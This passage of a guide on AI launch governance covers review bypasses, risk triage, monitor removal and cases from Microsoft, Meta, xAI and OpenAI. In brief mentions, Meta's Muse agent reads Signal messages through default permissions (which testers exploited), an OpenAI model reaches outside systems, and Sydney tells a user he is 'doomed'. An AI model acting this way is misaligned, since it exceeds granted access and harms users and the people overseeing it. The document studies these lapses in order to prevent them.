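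Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, later produced better evidence by running fuzzing tests on several versions of Office. Lipner reports that Kaminsky found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and 7 potential ones in Office 2010. These results don't depend on how Microsoft wrote its bulletins. However, the SDL required product teams to run fuzzing tests themselves, so the flaws that fuzzing finds would probably decline the most. Together, the figures make it likely that the SDL removed a lot of flaws, but they don't show how many or which part of the process removed them.

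In 2007 Microsoft had to fix a flaw in Windows Vista that the SDL had missed. Stone (2007), in *SDL lessons learned from MS07-017*, explains that the SDL team studied such cases to improve later products. Microsoft revised the process every January and July, using investigations into which test or tool could have caught each flaw.

### The stolen key

Microsoft kept using the SDL after the circumstances that produced it had changed. Product teams complained that it was too centred on Windows, so Microsoft adapted it to other products, to faster development and eventually to cloud services, which the company runs itself instead of shipping to customers.

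In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to prove that a login is genuine, which let them forge logins.

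Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But after a large cloud outage that year, it stopped replacing such keys by hand before it had finished building a system to replace them automatically. Nothing alerted staff when a key was too old. A separate error allowed a key meant for consumer accounts to open business accounts. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a log that Microsoft offered only to customers who paid extra.

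The board, a US government body that included experts from industry, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It also compared Microsoft with other cloud providers and found that they had protections Microsoft lacked, so its conclusion did not rest on hindsight alone. The board quoted Gates's memo and said the company had drifted from it. It recommended that Microsoft consider giving security work priority over new features until security had substantially improved, which was close to what Gates had asked for in 2002.

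The board criticised Microsoft's culture and governance rather than the SDL, but the case shows a weakness in any gate that only a launch can trigger. The decision to stop replacing keys didn't add anything to a product, so reviewers following the process Lipner and Howard describe would have had no reason to examine it. Product teams also rarely ask for approval to stop doing a tedious job that recently went wrong.

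Gates's memo might not have settled the matter either. In it, he asked employees to protect data but also to minimise downtime, and the Trustworthy Computing initiative aimed to make computing as dependable as electricity. Someone who stopped replacing keys after an outage could have cited the memo to justify the decision.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had announced a new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the board reported. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025), by April 2025 the programme had 28 objectives and had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months.

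Microsoft's fourth progress report, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), says that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. If there were still 28 objectives, that leaves ten without a stated status. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that phishing-resistant logins protected 99.97% of user-device combinations at the company, and that default settings stopped 83% of its software build systems from fetching code from unapproved sources. These are again Microsoft's own figures, and most measure how widely a protection is in place rather than how often attackers get past it.

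The news article *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* questions Microsoft's claim that the SFI is the largest security effort in history, noting that the company did not halt development of its main products as it had in 2002. A halt is good evidence that executives are serious, but it is a worse guide to results, because a default that blocks unapproved code keeps working after everyone has returned to their normal jobs. Still, the board had asked for security to come before features, and we can't tell from the number of engineers assigned to security whether any product manager had to give up a feature.

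Microsoft says it has learned that protections last only when a company checks them continuously instead of auditing them now and then. An automatic check on the age of signing keys would have caught the 2016 key years before the hackers used it.

### When executives stop paying attention

A compulsory process can preserve a company's routines. A banned function stays banned until somebody lifts the ban, and new engineers get security training even if the chief executive hasn't mentioned security that year. The Office results suggest that such routines can keep improving products long after the original emergency. They still need upkeep, and Howard warned in 2007 that skills and urgency might fade without continued training.

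A process can't make executives fund work it doesn't require. Replacing Microsoft's old login systems would have taken money and engineers that could have gone into new features, and the board found that the company had not given this work enough priority. The process also can't keep its own scope up to date. Someone had to persuade Microsoft to extend the SDL from software on a disc to services it ran every day, and a safety team may need similar support when its company moves from chatbots to agents that act on their own. A review can also remain formally in place while product teams answer the questionnaire in less detail and executives accept more exceptions.

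An AI safety team with strong executive support should use it to build automatic checks and get its powers in writing, since the support may not last. It should also treat removing a safeguard as a launch. Engineers who want to switch off a monitor because it caused an outage should need the same approval as for a risky new feature, and that approval should expire on a set date. If the monitor is still off after that date, someone outside the product team should get an alert. The alert will put the choice in front of an executive again, though it won't force anyone to pay for a replacement.

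## Why teams go around a review, and how to notice

Product teams sometimes launch without the required review, even at companies where almost everyone thinks the review is a good idea. The most useful research on why this happens comes from office computer security, where researchers have asked employees why they break rules whose purpose they accept.

### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the benefits and drawbacks they saw in complying, both for themselves and for the company. Drawbacks they expected mattered as well as those they had experienced, so a procedure's bad reputation could put people off before they had tried it.

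Beautement and colleagues concluded that each person will put only a limited amount of effort into security, and complies less once past that limit. They therefore advise companies to manage this effort as they would money, and to use it where compliance matters most. A company can also shift the limit by changing how employees see the burdens and benefits of complying.

A safety team shares this budget with every other department that asks product teams to do something. A product manager who already has to complete a privacy assessment, a security questionnaire and a legal review before each launch may fill in a forty-question safety form carelessly, even if it takes no longer than the others. If thirty of those questions have never changed a decision, cutting them will probably improve the answers to the other ten more than a talk about the importance of safety would.

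Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this idea, but not to measure anyone's limit. The idea also doesn't fit launch reviews perfectly, because it is about effort, while a review often mainly takes up a product team's time. A manager may be happy to fill in the form but unwilling to miss a release date. In that case, a shorter form won't help much unless the wait is shorter too.

### Shadow security

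*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analyses 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company in the US and UK. Participants volunteered through the company newsletter, and each received the equivalent of $40 for an interview of about 50 minutes. The company's head of information security promised that nobody would identify them or follow up on what they said. The interviewers asked about security policies and people's experience of them, without encouraging anyone to admit breaking the rules.

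All 118 people understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many broke the rules anyway. Fifty-three said that a security measure had blocked their work, and 43 had used unapproved practices in response. One had learned from colleagues to ask senders to change a file's extension so that the file would get through. Thirty-eight made their own arrangements because technical support was slow. Thirteen described staff using colleagues' accounts while they waited for their own. One new team member waited about four months for access and left shortly after getting it.

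Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the home-made protections that employees adopt when the official ones don't fit their work. In their study, 37 people wrote down passwords they couldn't remember and took some trouble to protect what they had written. Another employee copied files onto an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker, and deleted them afterwards. Deleting them may have felt responsible, but an attacker can often recover deleted files. Someone can sincerely try to reduce a risk and fail for a reason that only a specialist would know.

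At an AI company, a product team that can't get a review before its launch date might write its own list of 200 harmful requests, try them in an afternoon, and ship the feature when the model refuses nearly all of them. Skipping the review may feel reasonable because the team has done some real safety work, but its list probably lacks the attacks that took the safety team months to discover. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend learning from such workarounds, not just trying to stop them. The safety team could ask for the list to learn what worried the product team and how much testing it had time to do.

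Line managers had a large part in this. Fifty-seven participants said they had picked up security messages from talking with their manager or colleagues, and the three managers in the study had received no security training. Managers tolerated workarounds because they, too, cared more about getting the work done. Eight employees also said that the company seemed to ignore the problems they reported. The researchers warn that a lack of complaints doesn't prove a procedure works, since people may have stopped complaining because they found a way around it.

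The participants were volunteers at one company, and the counts show how many people mentioned a practice, not how often it happened. Later interviews at a different organisation produced more examples. *Comply or die is dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) had already analysed 126 interviews and found that employees saw a conflict between security and productive work. That analysis seems to draw on many of the same interviews, so it adds little independent support. None of this research covered launch reviews, where a few managers make a small number of large decisions. It is more useful for understanding why well-meaning people go around a gate than for estimating how many will.

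### Forms of bypass and their signs

A bypass usually leaves some trace, but most of the traces also have innocent explanations.

| Form of bypass | Sign it leaves | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a launch an experiment | The experiment has no end date, or its share of users keeps growing | The product team is still measuring something |
| Splitting a launch into small changes | One feature gets several "minor" changes in a few weeks | Engineers normally release work in small pieces |
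| Understating the risk | The review request describes less than the sales material does | Whoever wrote the request didn't know what the model could do |
| Submitting too late to refuse | The request arrives after customers have heard the launch date | Training finished late |
| Moving the work to internal use or to a partner | Many employees, or a partner's customers, use a model that has no approval | The rules don't clearly cover that use |
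| Not writing concerns down | The file on a risky launch contains no disagreement at all | Nobody disagreed |

Splitting a large change into small ones is easy to miss because the team may be acting honestly at every step. Suppose an assistant can read a user's email. In March it starts drafting replies, in April it sends drafts that the user approves, and in May it sends routine replies by itself. Each change looks small compared with the previous month's version. A reviewer should compare the May version with the last reviewed version, which may be the one that could only read email.

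A late request puts pressure on the reviewer to approve, because the only alternative seems to be a missed launch date. OpenAI prepared for this before launching GPT-4o in 2024. A company representative quoted by the Sun Journal realised that testing time would be tight and agreed a fallback plan with senior leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A fallback gives testers something to recommend other than delay, but it only helps if executives would launch the older version.

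Unwritten concerns are the hardest to detect. People may understandably prefer to raise a worry on a call instead of in a document, because a written warning may come up in a lawsuit and whoever receives it has to respond. A safety team can ask the lead engineer on every launch to record the most serious remaining worry, however small, so that a blank answer is suspicious. The company's lawyers may dislike this, and after a while some engineers will write the same harmless worry every time.

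### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 combined two of these forms, since it was a limited trial run by a partner. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In a submission to the UK's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) said that a model above agreed capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or any "downstream deployment". Yet Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India before the board had evaluated it.

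Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the episode in 2026 when testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Campbell didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but believed OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful, and to know that people were reliably following its safety processes.

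According to a summary of a New Yorker investigation by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, OpenAI advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test. Perhaps some staff knew about the plan but their leaders didn't know that Microsoft had carried it out.

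Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told the New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Microsoft had also been slow to disclose that it was testing a chatbot in India at all, as Semafor complained in 2023. That year another spokesperson said that the chatbot, codenamed Sydney, was based on "earlier models" and that testing had begun in late 2020.

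On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the company's Sydney chatbot had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those that other people got from the new Bing three months later. It isn't clear whether this user was talking to GPT-4. A safety team following up such a complaint would want to know which model produced the reply and who approved its use.

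The board evidently couldn't prevent Microsoft from switching the model on. OpenAI also had little leverage afterward, because it was developing its models on Microsoft's supercomputers. A company in this position can require approval in the contract, but it is safer to keep control of access to the model until the review is finished.

### Two changes to Grok

In May 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, publicly admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Early on May 14, someone had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation, for the version of Grok that answers users on X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI promised further checks on prompt changes,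 and VentureBeat reproduced its commitment to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could examine every change.

Something similar had happened in February, when an employee added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that the employee thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it. Fortune (2025) reports that users found the instruction because they could read Grok's prompts, and that xAI then removed it.

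If Babuschkin was right, the February case was ordinary haste. Editing a prompt takes minutes and feels trivial compared with training a model, even though the change can affect many users at once. But both explanations come from xAI, and a company has an incentive to blame one employee for an instruction that protected its owner from criticism. Whatever the motives, someone could still get around the review three months after the first incident. A release system that blocks a new prompt until a second person approves it is a much stronger safeguard than a reminder to ask colleagues.

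### Why the riskiest launches may go missing

A product team with a harmless feature has little reason to avoid review, because it expects quick approval. A team with a risky feature expects weeks of testing and perhaps a refusal, so it gains far more by avoiding review.

Suppose a company catches one in five of the product teams that skip review, then makes them go through the review and wait another four weeks as a penalty. A harmless feature would take two days to review, but a team that skips loses 4.4 working days on average, so it does better to submit. A risky feature would take six weeks to review, but a team that skips loses only two weeks on average. The penalty therefore deters only the team with the harmless feature. To deter the other team, the company would have to catch three in five of the teams that skip, or raise the penalty to 24 weeks.

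Real people don't calculate like this, and some factors have the opposite effect. A major launch is hard to hide, and its engineers may be worried enough to want a second opinion. The employees Beautement and colleagues interviewed also considered the benefit to the company, which is greatest when the danger is real. But an important launch may be secret even inside the company, and a senior executive may be pushing for it. Known cases can't settle the matter. The India test was apparently not very dangerous, but if a team had successfully bypassed review for something worse, it might never have come to light.

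Some reviews are also missed by accident. New employees don't know the rules, and busy ones forget that a prompt change counts as a launch. Someone in a hurry usually leaves the change in plain view, under its ordinary name, and submits the next one after a reminder. A product team that renames a feature after learning that the old name would trigger a review deserves a firmer response.

### Remedies and what they cost

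The most direct way to find launches that skipped review is to compare the company's release log with the safety team's review records and ask about every launch that has no match. The log should include changes to prompts, permissions and monitors, as well as each new group of employees given access to a model. Matching the two sets of records takes engineering time because they may use different names for the same feature, and many early mismatches will be false alarms.

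The comparison won't catch a launch that a product team wrongly recorded as exempt from review. The safety team can look for these by checking a random sample of exempt launches. If 15 of 300 exempt launches should have had a review, a sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only one should have, the chance of finding it is about 7%. Random checks are therefore good for discovering a widespread habit but poor at finding a single serious case, so reviewers should also check the exempt launches that reach the most people or give a model new capabilities.

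A promised review time, such as five working days, deals with the slowness that drove many of the employees Kirlappos and colleagues studied to make their own arrangements. To keep that promise, the company needs more reviewers than it can use in quiet weeks, and some decisions will still be hurried in busy ones. It also has to decide what happens when a review is late. If the launch goes ahead automatically, a product team can avoid review by submitting a confusing request and waiting. It is better to send the overdue request to an executive, who can find another reviewer or take responsibility for the delay.

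Some launches can't wait even five days. If a chatbot is giving users dangerous medical advice, the engineers need to change it that afternoon. A fast exception lets a named executive approve the change within an hour, as long as they write down the reason and set a date for the full review. But people will also use exceptions for convenience. If a fifth of all launches go through as exceptions, either the normal review is too slow or the executive approves too easily. Someone should read the recorded reasons to find out which.

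Amnesty means that a product team can report its own unreviewed launch without punishment. Employees in the shadow security study were open about their workarounds, which suggests that people will describe them when they feel safe, although those employees were talking to outside researchers and may have been unusually willing. With amnesty available, teams may launch first and confess later. To discourage this, the team should still have to put the launch through review, and may have to take it down in the meantime. The amnesty also shouldn't cover a team that launches without review again.

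Kirlappos and colleagues are sceptical of sanctions. When rule-breaking is widespread, a company would have to discipline an unmanageable number of people, and threats it doesn't carry out deter nobody. Heavy-handed enforcement also worsens relations with security staff. These objections are weaker for launches, because there are far fewer launches than passwords and each has a manager responsible for it. But fear of punishment could still lead people to write less down, which would hide evidence needed for the other remedies. Sanctions are therefore best kept for deliberate concealment and knowingly false descriptions of risk. Colleagues should also be able to see that the company applied them; Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what happened to the staff involved in the May change. If a manager set a date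 that left no time for review and told an engineer to meet it, the manager should face the penalty.

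## Sorting launches by risk so that reviewers see the dangerous ones

A safety team can't review every launch thoroughly and still give quick answers. Suppose a team has six reviewers who each work 60 days a quarter, for a total of 360 days, and product teams submit 240 launches that quarter. At five days per launch, the reviews would take 1,200 days. Making product teams wait would lead more of them to bypass review, while skimming every launch would give the most dangerous one as little attention as a new icon. The usual solution is triage, which means sorting launches into risk tiers and spending most of the reviewers' time on the riskier ones.

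### From a form to a risk tier

Triage begins with a short form that the product team fills in when it starts work on a launch. Fixed rules turn the answers into a tier, which determines how the launch is reviewed. At a company whose assistant can already read and send email, the tiers might look like this.

| Tier | Example | Review | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The assistant suggests subject lines | Automatic tests, and a reviewer reads the form | 0.1 day |
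| Medium | The assistant opens attachments from strangers | A reviewer attacks the feature and checks its safeguards | 2 days |
| High | The assistant chases unpaid invoices overnight | Threat modelling, extended testing by specialists, and a written recommendation to whoever decides | 15 days |

The form should ask factual questions, such as "Can the assistant send a message that the user hasn't seen?" Anyone can check the answer to that in the code. A product manager asked "Is this launch high-risk?" probably lacks the expertise to judge and has an incentive to say no.

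The most useful facts concern new capabilities, new users, autonomy and irreversibility. Earlier tests may not cover a new capability, and a product team can easily overlook one when it replaces the model behind an existing feature, because the new model may be able to do far more even though the screen looks the same. Who the new users are matters as well as how many there are, since a feature that was fine for accountants may be unsafe for thirteen-year-olds. Autonomy means how much the model can do before a person checks its work. An assistant that works alone all night can misread one instruction and send forty bad emails before anyone notices.

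Irreversibility probably deserves the most weight, because it determines whether the company can safely learn from a mistake. If engineers can switch off a bad feature within an hour and nobody has suffered lasting harm, a small trial with good monitoring may reveal more than a long review. That reasoning doesn't apply to a feature that might leak documents, because nobody can undo a leak.

One very bad answer on the form should be enough to put a launch in the high tier. Under a points system, the invoice assistant could end up in the middle tier even though it acts unsupervised and can't recall the emails it sends. It would score nothing on half the form, because it serves existing users and the company's assistant could already send email. The stricter rule only works if very bad answers are rare. If any new user counted as one, nearly every launch would land in the high tier.

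There is little public evidence about which questions best predict harm, so a company should test its own form. It could take the original proposals for some launches that went wrong and some that didn't, and have someone who doesn't know the outcomes fill in the form for each. If the answers put most of the harmful launches in the low-risk tier, the form needs different questions.

### Who answers, and who checks

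The engineer who built a feature should answer the questions, because they know it best. The safety team should write the rules that set the tier, so that product teams supply facts but don't choose their own level of review. Some teams will understate the risk on purpose. Honest teams also get answers wrong, often because they describe what a feature is for and leave out what else it could do.

*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes an example involving Meta's AI agent Muse. The agent reminded an employee to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she hadn't connected to it. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Testers working with Reuters then got Muse to retrieve Signal messages that way. Meta called the problems Reuters raised "isolated incidents" and said that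 Muse reaches other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. If a form had asked which apps the agent connects to, an engineer could have truthfully left out Signal. A question about everything the agent could read with its permissions would have been harder to answer wrongly.

Some harmful features also look trivial. In October 2026, Meta suspended a feature for sharing Muse chats after researchers got into 6,800 shared conversations, some containing internal company documents (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). A share button could easily be put in a low tier unless the form includes a question about whether the feature could make private information public.

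Software can fill in some of the form. A company's release system already has the list of permissions a feature requests, so it can enter those and leave the engineer to explain any that are surprising.

### Changing a launch's tier

The right tier for a feature can change after its first review. The company should send the feature back through the form when the product team gives it a new permission, replaces its model or opens it to a new group, and when its audience passes some fixed size. A serious incident in a similar product, including a competitor's, is another good reason to do so.

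Product teams also need a way to appeal, since any rule simple enough to automate will sometimes put a launch in the wrong tier. For example, a rule that sends every feature for children to the high tier will include a new font on a homework page. A senior member of the safety team can settle most appeals within a day or two, and the higher tier should apply until then. Engineers and reviewers should also be able to argue for a higher tier. Otherwise only product teams seeking a lower tier will appeal, and the high tier will gradually empty. If several teams win appeals on the same grounds, the safety team should change the rule.

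### How much a random audit can catch

Suppose the rules put 168 of the 240 launches in the low tier, 60 in the medium tier and 12 in the high tier. At the review times in the table, the tiers need about 17, 120 and 180 days, for a total of 317 days, or 88% of the team's capacity. Each high-tier launch gets 15 days, ten times what it would get if the reviewers divided their time equally among all 240.

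The remaining 43 days, about a week per reviewer, have to cover illness, appeals and any work on tools. The team can't send every doubtful case up a tier, because moving just three launches from medium to high adds 39 days and raises the load to 99%.

Now suppose the form misclassifies about 3% of low-tier launches, so about five of them are dangerous. Each gets less than an hour of a reviewer's time and will probably pass. To look for them, the team audits 17 low-tier launches at random and spends two days on each. The 17 have about a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. On average, the audits would find one dangerous launch every two quarters and miss about nine.

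The audits take 34 days and raise the load to 97%. Waiting times climb steeply as a team nears full capacity, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save a quiet week's spare hours for a busy one. In a simple model with a single queue, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1−ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. This ratio is about 7 at the original load and about 38 with the audits, so product teams wait roughly five times as long. A real team can reduce the waits by planning around known release dates, but they would still grow noticeably.

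Like random checks of exempt launches, these audits are mainly useful for measuring how often the form is wrong, and they do so slowly. If 25 of the 168 launches were dangerous, the team would still have about a 6% chance of finding none of them in its 17 audits. At the assumed error rate, the team would expect to find about two errors in a year's 68 audits, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

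Because random audits are mainly for measurement, the team can do them after launch, when it has quiet weeks, so that nobody has to wait for them. But any dangerous launch they uncover has already reached users.

An audit is much more valuable when it leads reviewers to other mistakes. If they find a dangerous launch that slipped through because the form had no question about shared links, they can search the rest of the low tier for features with shared links. They can also target some audits from the start at launches with a likely warning sign. Suppose 30 of the low-tier launches request a new permission, and four of the five dangerous ones are among them. Auditing 17 of those 30 has a 97% chance of finding at least one dangerous launch and finds more than two on average, in the same 34 days. But the team has to guess the warning sign correctly, and if it stops auditing at random, it may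 never learn that it guessed wrong. Ten targeted audits and seven random ones would be a reasonable split.

### Meta's automated reviews

For years, Meta's staff reviewed changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for possible harm, such as privacy violations or risks to children. A change couldn't go out to billions of users until they approved it. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. They had obtained internal documents describing the new process.

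A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them, and the team itself verifies that it has done so. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks, but the product team decides whether to ask for that review.

This last point is a bigger change than the automation, because it lets the people who want to launch decide whether a reviewer sees the project. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. The advocacy group EPIC objected to the automation itself, arguing in *Does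 Meta Care About User Safety?* that a risk assessment needs several kinds of expertise and an understanding of who will use the product and whom it will affect. Privacy teams might also lose their say in whether to delay launches, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*, which cites the news site The Information.

Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She thought a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much, but that people should still check the system.

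Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta's reply could still be accurate, because some changes in sensitive areas are low-risk, such as a new font on a children's page. That would depend on how reliably the system distinguishes such changes from riskier ones.

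The error rate matters more than the 90% figure, which isn't alarming in itself. In the worked example, 70% of launches get almost no human attention, which gives reviewers time for the other 30%. But at Meta's scale, even a low error rate would produce many mistakes. If the company did 20,000 reviews a year, automated 90% of them and got 1% of those wrong, 180 misjudged launches would go out each year.

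In October 2025, Meta reportedly laid off more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, said technology could now handle routine processes.

In a fuller account the following March, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) says that Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that in most cases AI does a first pass. The system fills in parts of the forms, scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. Experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and consequential cases. Meta wants manual work to be "the fallback".

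Protti says that this catches risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently. Both benefits are plausible, since software can review every proposal the day it's written and doesn't get tired. But Protti publishes no error rates and no results from the audits that Meta promised in 2025. The most informative figure would be how often human reviewers disagree with the system when they review the same launch without seeing its decision. The 2025 documents indicated that Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products in the European Union. If staff there still review features by hand, Meta could compare their decisions with the system's.

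Muse's problems came to light after Meta had automated much of its review, but that doesn't show that automation caused them, because human reviewers also overlook default permissions.

### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft also uses a form and automatic sorting, but it sends some uses of AI to a specialist team. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review between July 2025 and June 2026. Employees answer a few "fact-based questions", and software directs them to the requirements for the case's level of risk. Microsoft has added quality checks to make sure each launch gets an appropriate assessment.

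The Sensitive Uses programme, which the company's Office of Responsible AI runs, covers systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets healthcare first could
- cause serious physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory could
- restrict human rights, as cameras that discourage people from gathering in public could

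Product teams must notify the office of any such use. Microsoft also has a list of "restricted uses" with specific limits on development or deployment, according to its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The programme has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including more than 450 in the latest year. Over 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar kinds of autonomy. Nearly 30% were systems that Microsoft built for a particular customer, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences. Reviewing the model alone would miss some risks, because a model that is harmless in one customer's office may be sensitive in another's hospital.

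Because Microsoft's criteria describe harm to people, they don't go out of date whenever the technology changes. But a general-purpose assistant has no particular use, so its developers may not realise that the criteria apply to it. To address this, Microsoft started an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to examine capabilities such as memory and computer control before it has a formal policy on them. The company has also put a memory feature through Sensitive Uses review, according to Microsoft's summary of its case studies.

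A caseload shows how busy reviewers are, but not how many sensitive launches never reached them or what the reviews changed. Microsoft gave some evidence of what reviews changed in 2023, when it said it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

### How banks rank their models

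Banks use statistical models to predict, for example, which borrowers are likely to repay, and US regulators have long advised them on how closely to check each model. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current advice, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

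Under the guidance, a model's "materiality" depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business relies on the model, which the bank might measure by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is how important the model's use is, and meeting a regulatory requirement generally counts as important. The guidance treats materiality separately from risks inherent in a model's design, such as complexity or poor data. A simple formula that prices every mortgage may therefore need more scrutiny than a complex model that forecasts demand for stationery.

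A bank may do little more than list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. AI companies could treat low-tier launches the same way, recording what would move each one to a higher tier. The Federal Reserve also advises banks to consider further analysis before using a model beyond its original purpose.

Sorting launches one at a time can miss risks that they share. Under the guidance, banks should also assess the combined risk of their models, because models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail together. If forty low-tier features at an AI company depend on one content filter, a flaw in the filter affects all forty. Any change to that filter should go in the high tier, even if none of the features belongs there.

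Exposure is a less reliable guide to risk in AI than in banking. A bank's losses from a bad credit model depend partly on how much it has lent, but harm from an AI system needn't grow with the number of users. The OpenAI model that reached outside systems in July 2026 had no customers. A safety team that borrows the banks' method shouldn't put a launch in the low tier just because it will have few users.

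The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". They were still planning to ask for information about them in July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Until they issue guidance on these systems, banks have to decide for themselves how closely to check an AI agent.

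## Building a paved road: what security engineers learned

Sorting launches by risk lets a few reviewers handle more launches, but they still can't keep up if the number keeps growing. Security engineers faced this problem in the 2010s, when many companies went from releasing software every few weeks to releasing it many times a day.

In 2011, Jason Chan went within a week from leading security at VMware to working at Netflix. VMware, a software company, updated its online services once a month. Each update took them offline for 12 to 18 hours and involved 50 or 60 people in a room and a list of steps more than 100 pages long. At Netflix, engineers released code dozens of times a day. Chan had trained on reviews like those in Microsoft's mandatory process, and he soon saw that they wouldn't work at Netflix.

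A security team that spends two days reviewing each of twelve releases a year spends 24 days on review. At 30 releases a day, even a 15-minute review of each would fill one reviewer's working day, and 15 minutes is too short to understand most changes. If the company makes developers wait for review, they save up their changes and release them together, which makes it harder to tell which change was responsible when something breaks.

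AI has made the problem worse, because it writes code faster than people can check it. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey report in which software teams describe growing pressure on their reviews.

### Security work moves into development

In DevOps, the people who write software also help to run it, and they use automation to release small changes often. DevSecOps adds security to this process. Scanners check the code whenever a developer changes it, monitors watch it after release, and security engineers spend more of their time building those checks than inspecting finished products. Developers at DocuSign could ask the security team to look at a change by tagging the team in the code review, according to tl;dr sec.

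This meant security staff had to give up a familiar role. In O'Reilly's *Shifting the Security Team to a DevOps Mindset*, a security leader writes about having to stop thinking of security as "a gatekeeper or blocker".

DevSecOps can easily turn into handing security chores to developers. When Chan met someone whose chief technology officer wanted every engineer to think "security first", Chan told her he wanted almost the opposite, with engineers free to concentrate on the work they were hired for. Engineers stayed at Netflix for about 18 to 24 months on average, so he preferred to spend money on systems a newcomer could use safely rather than on training people who would soon leave.

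### Do approval boards make releases safer?

Much of the case against gates in software rests on surveys by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that now belongs to Google Cloud. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), almost 1,000 people who work with software answered questions about how their organisations release it. The researchers used four measures:

- how often a team releases changes
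- how long a finished change takes to reach users
- how long the team takes to restore service after an incident
- what share of changes cause a problem that needs fixing

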